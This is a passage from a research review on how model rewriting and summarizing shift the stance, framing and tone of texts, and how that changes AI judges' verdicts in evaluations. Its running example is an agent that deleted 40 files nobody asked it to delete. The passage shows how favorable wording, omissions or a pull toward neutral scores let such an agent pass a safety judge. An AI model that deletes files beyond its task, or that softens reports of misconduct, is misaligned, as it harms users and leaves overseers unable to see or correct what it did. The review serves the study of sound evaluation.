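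Whether negative wording makes a model look better or worse can also depend on the test. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) gave eight models questions about people from different social groups where the right answer was "unknown". Measured bias was about twice as large when the question asked about something negative. On a second test, which counted harmful replies to prompts containing stereotypes, the models did worse with positive wording. Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful replies to 8.8% of the positive prompts and 3.5% of the negative ones. The researchers think that a flattering stereotype is harder to recognize as harmful. These models were taking the tests rather than judging them, but the evaluator's wording still affected their scores, and an evaluator could not correct both tests by assuming that negative wording always makes a model look worse.

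### Rewriting the material itself

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing an evaluation that uses a rewriter. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite them in opposite directions. For instance, one version might emphasize a paper's favorable comparisons while the other played them down. They instructed both models to preserve the methods, results and scientific meaning. Five AI reviewers then scored the papers.

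Giving the evidence more emphasis raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and giving it less lowered the score by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty added 0.19 points, and more cautious ones took away 0.35. Making the vocabulary more sophisticated or simpler made almost no difference. For comparison, a stricter reviewing prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points. The effect of emphasis was still big enough to matter for borderline papers, changing the probability of at least a weak recommendation to accept by 13 percentage points on average.

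After rewriting, low-scoring papers tended to score higher and high-scoring papers lower. Some of this would happen even if rewriting had no effect, because an unusually high or low first score is partly luck. Comparing the two opposite versions of each paper largely avoids this problem.

Some rewrites may have changed what a paper claimed, because the rewriters could revise captions, tables and the interpretation of results, while the automatic checks covered structural elements such as citations, labels and code. The experiment also used deliberate slants, so it measures how reviewers respond to a slant, not how often an ordinary rewriter would introduce one.

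### Whether stronger judges are steadier

Stronger models are usually steadier, but how much steadier depends on the kind of wording. The table compares weaker and stronger models from the same developer. The inconsistency figures come from Hwang and colleagues, and the accuracy gaps come from Kim and colleagues. The review scores are averages of Li and colleagues' results across both rewriters and both reviewing prompts.

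| What changes | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Negated question: inconsistent verdicts | Llama 3.2 1B: 66.3% | Llama 3.3 70B: 7.9% |
| Negated question: inconsistent verdicts | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: 47.7% | Qwen 2.5 72B: 7.0% |
| Negated question: inconsistent verdicts | GPT-4o: 7.6% | GPT-5: 5.8% |
| Question names a right or wrong option: accuracy gap | Llama 3.1 8B: 50 points | Llama 3.1 70B: 6 points |
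| Question selects a helpful or misleading detail: accuracy gap | Llama 3.1 8B: 6.5 points | Llama 3.1 70B: 6.4 points |
| Paper rewritten in opposite directions: gap in review score | GPT-5 mini: 0.34 | GPT-5.5: 0.13 |

Replacing very small models brings the largest gains. Once a judge is reasonably capable, progress on negated questions is slower, and GPT-5 did no better than the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The larger Llama model was affected far less by a suggested answer but no less by selective emphasis, though emphasis effects did shrink with size in some other model families.

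Larger models are not always more stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size within a model family did not predict stability when a question was reworded without changing its direction. In the tests by Lim and colleagues, the gap between positive and negative wording was generally smaller for larger models, but on questions about disability it was 27 points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google and 6 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

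Recent judges from different companies also differ in how much wording affects their scores. Toned-down rewrites lowered Claude Sonnet 5's scores by an average of 0.29 to 0.37 points, depending on the rewriter and the reviewing prompt, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Both models are older than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models available by late 2026, so these results may not hold for those. Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models remain just as sensitive, but their evidence is how often GPT-5.1 agreed with GPT-4o, and two judges can disagree even if rewording changes neither one's scores.

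A judge's verdicts can also stay the same across wordings because it ignores its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the scoring criterion for 1,000 medical conversations but kept the responses the same. Every verdict should have reversed, but Gemma's did in only 16.8% of pairs and Llama's in 32.2%. Such a judge could have looked very dependable in a test that used only equivalent wordings.

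## How models shift a text's stance when asked to preserve it

Li and colleagues slanted their rewrites on purpose, but people usually ask a model to improve or restyle a text without changing its meaning. Most tests of whether models preserve the meaning use opinion texts, where a change of stance is easier to detect than in an agent's work log.

### Editing posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models edit human texts on 13 topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and the death penalty. Some texts were tweets to improve, and others were single-sentence arguments to turn into posts. The standing instructions were to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The requests were equally bland, such as "Improve the following post". Each text was rewritten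 15 times, with five attempts at each of three requests.

The team scored the stance of each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, the team averaged the lists for texts labelled "in favor" and, separately, for texts labelled "against". A new text's score depends on which average it is closer to. Five embedding models scored every text, and the final score is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate models. It matched the existing labels for about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments.

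If *x* is the score of the original and *y* the score of the rewrite, the bias is

β = *y* − *x*

One tweet complained that trying to make the world better "makes me ugly. #feminist" and had a stance score of 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B's version called the writer "unapologetically beautiful" and scored 0.965, a change (β) of 0.261. One such change doesn't show a slant, because an editor that makes every post more forceful would raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores. The team therefore estimated the average β over balanced samples of up to 200 supporting and 200 opposing tweets per topic. If an editor strengthens both sides equally, the changes cancel out, so an average above or below zero means that one side gained.

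Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the tweets' stance on average on all six topics, towards "in favor" on five and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic had no clear bias. In *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, their announcement of the study, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) list some of the shifts the models shared: towards gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty.

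These averages exclude rewrites that ended up on the opposite side from the original, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to publish them. In an evaluation, the source text's author usually isn't there to reject a bad rewrite, so the excluded cases matter too. The table shows how often these reversals occurred for Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favor | Gemma 3 12B: in favor → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favor | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favor → against |
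|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

When Gemma edited tweets about Trump, about 8% reversed stance in each direction, as random error would produce. On feminism, nearly all the reversals went in one direction. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer texts, but its reversals leaned in the same direction as Gemma's on the first four topics.

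Some reversals look more like misreadings than opinions. One tweet read "@UN ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING. #climatechangehoax". The model Ministral 3 8B took the sarcasm literally, rewrote the tweet as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice, and replaced the hashtag with #ClimateAction. If sarcasm is more common on one side of a debate, a model that takes it literally will shift stances in one direction even if it favors neither side.

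Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a social network in which many users edit their posts with Gemma. Average opinion on abortion shifted by as much as 8.9 times what the edits alone would have caused. The shift grew because users repeatedly influenced one another, which doesn't normally happen in an evaluation.

### Where the slant comes from

To test whether models edit texts towards their own opinions, the team asked them to write a statement about each topic and scored the statements with the same classifiers. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and its editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). An evaluator choosing a rewriter would therefore learn little about how the candidate models edit by asking for their opinions.

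Atheism is the clearest exception. The models wrote favorable statements about it, yet their edits tended to move tweets against it. Gemma, for example, turned a tweet saying that Jesus "wasn't real" into one saying that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us". This may be because models make posts warmer and more respectful, which would weaken whichever side mocks more, but the study didn't test this.

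A slant can also come from the instructions. The social network X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the AI model Grok to add background to a user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published prompt and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok gave three claims per run, 1,170 in total, and GPT-5.4 labelled the stance of each.

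Among claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half supporting and 4% opposing for pro-life posts. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the team estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The team then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the gap came from the third: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The guideline doesn't mention abortion and even includes an instruction to remain objective, so someone reading the prompt could easily have missed its effect. The audit covers one topic and a small set of posts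 from 2016, and Grok was adding context rather than rewriting, but the method would work on any rewriter whose instructions are available.

### When a grammar edit changes the argument

Those results don't show how a human editor would have changed the same texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student received feedback from an expert and revised the essay by hand. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the same first drafts using the same feedback.

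The models received five kinds of instruction: revise the essay generally, edit it minimally, edit its grammar, complete it from its first paragraph, or expand it. In embedding space, the students' own revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions generally moved them further and in a common direction, into a region where no human essay lay. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret that direction as support for self-driving cars. They base this on reading examples, since a change in style can also shift an embedding.

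In one example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the comparison but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the sentence now contradicts itself. The edit also removed "perhaps" and added a phrase about reaping the cars' advantages. The edited sentence would point a judge to the wrong answer about whether the student thought the benefits outweighed the costs.

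Errors like this may be less common when a model is asked only to fix grammar. Grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the essays about three times as far when the prompt included expert feedback (0.033 against 0.012 for Gemini, and 0.042 against 0.013 for GPT-5-mini), so much of the movement probably came from the models acting on comments about content. The "minimal" edit is also misnamed, because its prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows changes throughout. An evaluator who needs only clean grammar can reduce the risk by asking only for grammar fixes.

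The direction of a shift in tone also depends on the models and on how researchers measure it. Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words and found increases of 37–54% in positive language and 24–38% in negative language. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had older open models improve argumentative texts, including essays from the same collection. The texts' sentiment scores became more negative for all the English texts and much more positive for a set of short German ones. An evaluator therefore can't assume that rewriting makes a text sound more positive, or correct for the shift with a fixed adjustment.

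Abdulhai and colleagues also compared peer reviews of about 9,000 papers for the 2026 ICLR conference, choosing papers that had one human review and one that detection software had classified as AI-generated. They write in the abstract that the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, but the averages in the results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The AI-generated reviews also praised reproducibility more than twice as often as the human reviews, and clarity about a third less often.

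Both groups of reviews covered the same papers, so differences in the papers can't explain the gap. But this isn't a clean test of rewriting, because there is no source text to compare with the final review. Some reviewers may have asked a model to assess the paper from scratch instead of rewriting their own assessment. Reviewers who use AI may also be more generous than those who don't, and the detection software can misclassify reviews. A clean test would have a model polish reviews written by people, then ask the same kind of reader to infer a score from each version.

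### Keeping the facts but serving a goal

Most of the rewriters described so far had no goal beyond improving the text. A rewriter in an evaluation might have another goal, for example if its prompt says it works for the team that wants to release the product. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how such a goal affects how fixed facts are presented.

Each of their 160 scenarios gives a model three favorable and three unfavorable facts about something a person has to decide on, such as an insurance plan or a retirement fund. The model writes a short summary to help the person decide. In the neutral version, the only instruction is to write a summary based on the facts. In the other version, the instructions give the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrollment in the plan. The facts and their order in the prompt stay the same, and the goal doesn't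 mention leaving anything out.

Across 12 model configurations, the summaries kept nearly all the facts. Giving the model a goal lowered the share of unfavorable facts they included only from 99.6% to 98.5%, but it made the favorable fact in a pair of favorable and unfavorable facts come first about 11 percentage points more often. The framing also shifted toward the goal. A judge model scored each statement of a fact 1 if its wording favored the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal, and the average score rose by 0.20.

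In one scenario, a family could pay up to $8,900 a year under an insurance plan. The neutral summary gave this figure and described the limit as high, while the goal-driven summary used the phrase "just $8,900" and presented a lack of ordinary out-of-network coverage as an "emergency safety net". The goal-driven summary included all six facts, but it also included a claim that none of them supported, that the restriction kept premiums low. Checking the summary against the facts should have caught this addition.

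Two people then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They judged that the goal-driven summary gave a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the largest measured distortion, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the smallest.

An added instruction not to soften or amplify any fact reduced the framing shift from 0.18 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.23 to 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Such an instruction is worth including, but some of the shift remained. *JANUS* measures each model against its own neutral summary, so it doesn't detect a slant that appears equally in both versions.

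### Whether the measurements hold up

Models did much of the scoring in these studies, so a consistent scoring error could look like a bias in the rewriter. The classifiers that Tsirtsis and colleagues used learned from human texts how each side sounds. If people who oppose feminism tend to tweet rudely, a polite tweet against feminism might score closer to "in favor" even though its stance hasn't changed. In another case, Gemma 3 27B rewrote a tweet that joked about people asking whether the writer would become a vicar. The rewrite was more emphatic but hardly more opposed to atheism, yet the tweet's score on atheism dropped from 0.231 to 0.061.

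The team checked the scores by telling Gemma 3 12B that it held conservative or liberal views, and the measured biases moved in the expected directions. This shows that the scores respond to stance, but this check can't rule out a constant error caused by style. Some changes are obvious without a classifier, such as when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder with #ProChoice.

Better evidence comes from human readers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version, which the writer could edit. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

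On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. They also made political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme. The changes in confidence and optimism go in one direction, but extremity has no fixed political direction, since supporters and opponents can both seem more extreme.

These figures include cases where the model was given only a rating or a list of bullet points and had to supply the rest. Across 20 scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph, so the effect of rewriting is smaller than the headline figures suggest. In a follow-up experiment, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the increase in extremity.

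The writers edited only 23% of the AI versions, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. An author's approval of a rewrite is therefore weak evidence that readers will get the same impression from it as from the original.

The human ratings also help answer a second objection, that small models dominate some of the samples. Eight of the nine models in the study of contested topics were open models, several with only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and Llama and Qwen models made up eight of the 12 configurations in *JANUS*. Stronger models seem less likely to reverse a text's stance, as GPT-5.6 Luna's lower rates suggest, but they may not be much better at avoiding subtler framing. In *JANUS*, GPT-5.4's framing shift was 0.196, close to the average for all models.

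### Whether neutral-sounding text is unslanted

A rewriter can make a text sound more neutral while making its content more one-sided. One of the student essays conceded that "both sides make valid points" before favoring self-driving cars. GPT-5-mini's general revision removed the concession and said that "a careful assessment" shows the benefits outweigh the risks. Some evaluators may still want a neutral style because it can remove insults and sales talk, or help hide who wrote the text.

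A rewriter can also move a text's stance towards the middle. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to an AI assistant. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without access. The heavy users chose to rely on the assistant, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

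This kind of pull is still a directional shift whenever the source texts are mostly on one side of the middle. The simplest version of the network model that Tsirtsis and colleagues built gives a way to calculate it. Suppose a rewriter changes a score *x* to

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

where *ν* is the score that the rewriter leaves unchanged and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original difference from *ν* survives. The change is then

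*f*(*x*) − *x* = (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *x*)

The formula can be applied to a hypothetical safety evaluation that scores how serious an agent's misconduct sounds, from 0 to 1. If *ν* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.6, a log that scores 0.9 becomes a summary that scores 0.74, one that scores 0.8 drops to 0.68, and one that scores 0.2 rises to 0.32. If the judge fails any agent that scores above 0.7, the agent with the 0.8 log now passes, as does every other agent with an original score between 0.70 and 0.83. The rewriter applies the same rule to every log, but every verdict it changes favors the agent, because scores move toward 0.5 and so no score can rise past 0.7. With a threshold of 0.3, every changed verdict would go against the agent.

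The average β would not show this pull in a balanced sample. If half the texts score 0.8 and half score 0.2, the first group's scores fall by 0.12, the second group's rise by 0.12, and the average change is zero. An evaluator looking for a pull toward the middle has to examine the two groups separately.

A rewriter can also make texts more alike by moving them towards one end of a scale rather than the middle. In the British study, AI assistance raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure, but by only 2.6 points for writers who already sounded confident. If a rewriter did the same to agents' reports, a judge would find it harder to tell a tentative result from a firm one.

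Neutral wording helps only if the removed wording was irrelevant to the verdict. Insults in a post are a distraction when an evaluator is checking its facts, but they are evidence when the evaluator is deciding whether the post is abusive. In the case of the 40 deleted files, a rewriter could write that the agent "removed 40 files during the reorganization", which is accurate and neutral but omits that nobody had asked for the deletions.

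## How summaries change what a judge sees and decides

A summarizer can frame a text in more ways than an editor can, because it discards most of the text and rewords the rest. The judge usually decides without seeing the original.

### Lost information and changed framing

A summarizer chooses which facts about the 40 deleted files to include, which verb to use, what order to put the facts in, and how much to compress them. If the summary opens with the successful reorganization and mentions the deletions only in its last line, they look like a detail. Compression can turn the 40 deletions into "various housekeeping changes", which is true but leaves the judge unaware that any files are gone.

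A summary *loses information* when it leaves out a fact that bears on the verdict. It *changes the framing* when it includes the fact but gives it a different weight through wording or position. An evaluator can often tell the two apart by putting the missing fact back and asking the judge again. Suppose the judge clears an agent after reading that it "cleaned up 40 unused files". If the judge condemns the agent once the summary adds that nobody had asked for this, the problem was the missing fact. If the judge still clears the agent, but condemns it when a summary with the same facts says "deleted" instead of "cleaned up", the problem was the wording.

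A summarizer that drops facts at random only loses information, but one that mostly drops unfavorable facts also uses emphasis framing. A longer summary might restore the missing facts but still use favorable wording, such as describing deletions as a clean-up.

### How often summaries change the tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled the tone of every source text and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models and both kinds of text.

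The rate ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3 4B on interviews. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives an average of 21.86% for four older models. Adding Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B raised the average. Both changed the label on more than 40% of the interviews, so the newer models did not preserve tone better than the older ones.

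Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. In their replies to reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it made independent mistakes on 8% of the reviews and 8% of the summaries, about 15% of the pairs would get different labels even if no summary changed the tone (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). Three of the six models had about that rate on reviews. Labelling errors probably account for fewer changes than this, because the labeller is likely to make the same mistake on a review and its summary, and because star ratings don't always match what customers write.

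Summaries can change the sentiment of many reviews without shifting it in one direction overall. The earlier version lists the changes by direction for its four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries made 7.9% of the reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative, so the changes almost cancel out. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, made 10.7% more positive and 23.8% more negative. A judge reading GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries would make errors in both directions, while Phi-3-mini's summaries would make products look worse overall.

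In one example, a customer praised a tablet's speed, weight and looks, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the review, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the original neutral but the summary negative. The summary mentioned the apps, the customization and the decision to return the tablet, but dropped the other praise, including that the customer still enjoyed it "most of the time". A judge could correctly tell from this summary whether the customer was satisfied, but would miss several of the tablet's strengths if asked to weigh them against its weaknesses.

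Alessa and colleagues also measured *primacy bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to the beginning of the source text. They split each text into thirds and used an embedding model to compare each third with the summary. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. On average, 10.12% of summaries were biased, rising to 23.7% when Gemma 3 27B summarized reviews. An agent's log often begins with a plan and some harmless preparation, so a summarizer with this bias could make a badly behaved agent look better.

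The measure assumes that every part of a text deserves equal weight. The conference's area chair, who oversaw the reviews, doubted that this holds for interviews, because summarizing a text would be pointless if all its parts mattered equally. An interview's opening often introduces the subject, so a good summary might well resemble the opening.

### What readers bought

*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an article from UC San Diego, describes an experiment by a team at the university in which 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. The university and the abstract of the team's paper both describe this as "32% more likely". The difference is 32 percentage points, which means people were about 62% more likely to say they would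 buy after reading a summary (84 / 52 ≈ 1.62). People who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

Alessa and colleagues used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, so the result doesn't apply to summaries in general. In the paper's earlier version, such reversals make up about 4% of each model's review summaries. The experiment shows that a badly skewed summary can change a decision, but ordinary summaries would have a much smaller effect on average.

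It also doesn't separate the effects of lost information and changed framing. A positive summary of a negative review probably leaves out some complaints, and a reader who never sees a complaint about the battery has no reason to worry about it. Isolating the effect of tone would have required a second summary that listed the same strengths and weaknesses in less enthusiastic words.

### Eighteen attempts at a remedy

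The team tried 18 ways to reduce these problems and the factual errors it also studied. UC San Diego reports that none worked in every case. The table uses results from the earlier version of the paper to show how five of them affected Llama 3 8B's summaries of Amazon reviews.

| Method | Tone label changed | Too much weight on the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Summarize each third separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
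| Adjust the randomness of word choice | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Tell the model to avoid omissions and framing | 15.2% | 22.9% |

Of the five remedies, the best one for tone improved the result by only 0.9 percentage points, or nine reviews in a thousand, and all five made the primacy score worse. Even summarizing each third of the source text separately, at about equal length, more than doubled that score. The increase may reflect how the score works as much as what the method does, because the summaries also became more similar to the source text overall.

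Making negative words less likely would be a bad choice for a safety evaluation. It had the lowest rate of changed labels, but it achieved this by adding its own slant. A summarizer that avoids negative words would have trouble reporting that an agent ignored a warning.

Telling Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summarizer also had mixed results. Changes in tone increased slightly on reviews and fell slightly on interviews, from 21.9% to 21.0%. Evaluators can't assume that instructing a summarizer to be neutral will make its summaries neutral.

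### Comparing models with human summarizers

One reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the models were any worse than people. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) made that comparison for news in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They collected 15,499 short summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems and classified each as framed or not framed. A framed summary presents the article through a recognizable interpretation, for example by assigning blame or using evaluative words.

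In one case, a human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article changed the framing by describing the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over its meat products, and it left out the names of the animals.

Three OpenAI models voted on each label. To check them, an expert in linguistics classified 320 summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels, but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for these errors by counting each summary as 0.778 or 0.163 instead of 1 or 0. If the models label a share *p* of a system's summaries as framed, its corrected framing rate is

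0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*) = 0.163 + 0.615*p*

Human summaries had a corrected rate of 31% for health and science and about 53% for political news. Larger models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often exceeded these rates, and nearly all did for political news. Smaller models often scored below the human rate, though Pastorino and Moosavi think this was partly because the models' summaries were too poor to convey a clear interpretation.

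Models trained further on the BBC summaries also had lower framing rates than the versions they started from, with a 95% interval for the reduction of about 8 to 19 percentage points. An evaluator might therefore reduce framing by training a summarizer on examples in the preferred style, although the summarizer would then copy any framing in those examples.

The correction uses the same two numbers for every system, so it won't remove the added error if the voting models make more mistakes on GPT-4's summaries than on others. The 320 expert labels cover 27 systems, which is too few to check each system separately. The labels also don't record the direction of the framing, so two summaries of a political story could both count as framed while favoring opposite sides. A high framing rate therefore doesn't mean that a judge's verdicts will shift one way.

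### The same care needs in a man's and a woman's notes

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used a design that does reveal direction. Rickman took 617 of London social workers' notes on older people's needs and had Llama 3 write a gender-swapped version of each. "Mrs Smith", who couldn't move around her flat independently, became "Mr Smith" with the same difficulty. Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

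Each pair described the same needs, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the summarizer. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma wrote more negative summaries for men, mentioned their physical and mental health more often, and described their conditions more directly. It played down women's needs more often than men's.

Councils allocate care according to need, so summaries that make the men's health sound worse could get them more help. Rickman didn't ask anyone to allocate care from the summaries, so his results show which way the wording shifted but not how that affects decisions.

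Before scoring the summaries, Rickman ran three tone classifiers on the original notes and dropped one because it gave different scores to otherwise identical notes about men and women. Llama 3's good result also calls for a little caution, because all the models were summarizing notes that Llama 3 had cleaned up and gender-swapped, although Rickman checked that both versions matched in number of sentences and words per sentence.

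### From the document to the verdict

The studies above each examine either the summary or a reader's response to selected summaries. The search experiment by Mohtadi and colleagues covers the whole process, from the source document to an AI judge's verdict. In it, GPT-4o and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded web documents and GPT-4o's summaries of them.

The table gives the percentage of documents graded irrelevant in the three test collections, DL-19, DL-20 and RAG-24.

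| Judge and material | DL-19 | DL-20 | RAG-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors, full documents | 55.0 | 68.3 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o, full documents | 46.6 | 56.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o, 80-token summaries | 50.0 | 60.6 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o, 120-token summaries | 49.7 | 59.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full documents | 46.5 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 80-token summaries | 55.4 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 120-token summaries | 55.2 | 62.7 | 35.9 |

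Summaries raised the share of documents that GPT-4o judged irrelevant by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the length of the summary hardly mattered. Llama's verdicts were erratic. On DL-20, it judged 30.0% of documents irrelevant when it read 80-token summaries and 62.7% when it read 120-token ones, although the same model wrote both sets. An evaluator who tested the summaries only with GPT-4o would have missed this.

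One likely reason for the shift towards "irrelevant" is that the summarizer wasn't given the search query when it picked out the main ideas. If a document answered the query in a passing remark, the summary could easily leave that remark out. A summary of the agent's log could also leave out the missing permission as a minor detail if the summarizer wasn't told that the judge would check for permission.

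Lost information may not explain all of the change in grades. On RAG-24, GPT-4o also gave the top grade to 5.2% of documents when it read 80-token summaries, compared with 3.2% when it read the full documents. A summary can omit a passing remark from one document and make the main point of another stand out, which would produce more grades at both ends of the scale.

The DL-19 documents were also very short. Judging about 9,200 of them took 3.2 million tokens with the full texts and 3.1 million with the 80-token summaries, so the summaries saved only about 10 tokens per document, a rough estimate because the totals are rounded. GPT-4o's verdicts still moved by 3.4 points. The summarizer might have cut the few words that mattered, or its rewording might have affected the judge. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the team varied the length of the summaries but not their framing.

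### Agreement and rankings

Summaries barely changed GPT-4o's agreement with people on individual documents, although its totals moved closer to the human totals. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With 80-token summaries, kappa was 0.583 on DL-19, 0.561 on DL-20 and 0.493 on RAG-24, compared with 0.582, 0.560 and 0.493 for full documents. GPT-4o called more documents irrelevant when it read summaries, but it was hardly any better at picking the ones that people had called irrelevant.

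Llama gained more from the summaries. The 120-token summaries raised its weighted kappa on all three collections, for example from 0.198 to 0.247 on RAG-24. With 80-token summaries, its agreement rose on DL-19 and fell on the other two. Removing distracting text can help a weaker judge, but these results give no simple rule for how much to remove.

Researchers often use such grades to rank search systems, so Mohtadi and colleagues also compared rankings for the 37 systems in DL-19 and the 59 in DL-20. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders is

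(1 − *τ*) / 2

On DL-19, the system ranking based on GPT-4o's grades had a tau of 0.892 with the human ranking when GPT-4o read full documents and 0.922 when it read 80-token summaries. This means the two rankings disagreed on about 5.4% of system pairs with full documents and 3.9% with summaries. On DL-20, tau was nearly the same with full documents (0.938) and summaries (0.937). These results score each system on its first ten results. With another common score, summaries improved GPT-4o's tau on both collections.

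This is good evidence for summaries. Rankings can stay stable while grades shift because a judge that grades every system more strictly may leave their order unchanged. But if an evaluation reports how many agents passed a fixed threshold, stricter grading can change the result even when the order stays the same.

The result is weaker for the top places in the ranking. On a measure that gives those places more weight, the overlap between GPT-4o's ranking and the human ranking on DL-20 fell from 0.792 with full documents to 0.698 with 80-token summaries, but with the other search score it rose slightly, from 0.927 to 0.950. Llama's rankings were less dependable. With that second search score, its tau on DL-20 was 0.738 for full documents, 0.599 for 80-token summaries and 0.917 for 120-token summaries, so the share of pairs in the wrong order ranged from about 4% to 20%.

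The team had checked the summarizer, GPT-4o, on a separate set of texts by having it rate its own summaries. It rated them between 4.36 and 4.74 out of 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. None of these ratings measures slant, and they did not predict how differently Llama would respond to the two lengths.

### Adding a summary to the original material

An evaluator can also give the judge both a summary and the source text. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, using AI models that look for mistakes in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to test AI systems. The models examined 50 biology tasks in which human experts had found 24 problems. Each model read the task's instructions, reference solution and grading rules. In a second round, it also read a summary of an agent's attempt at the task.

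| Auditing model | Problems found without summaries | Problems found with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 (45.8%) | 16 (66.7%) |
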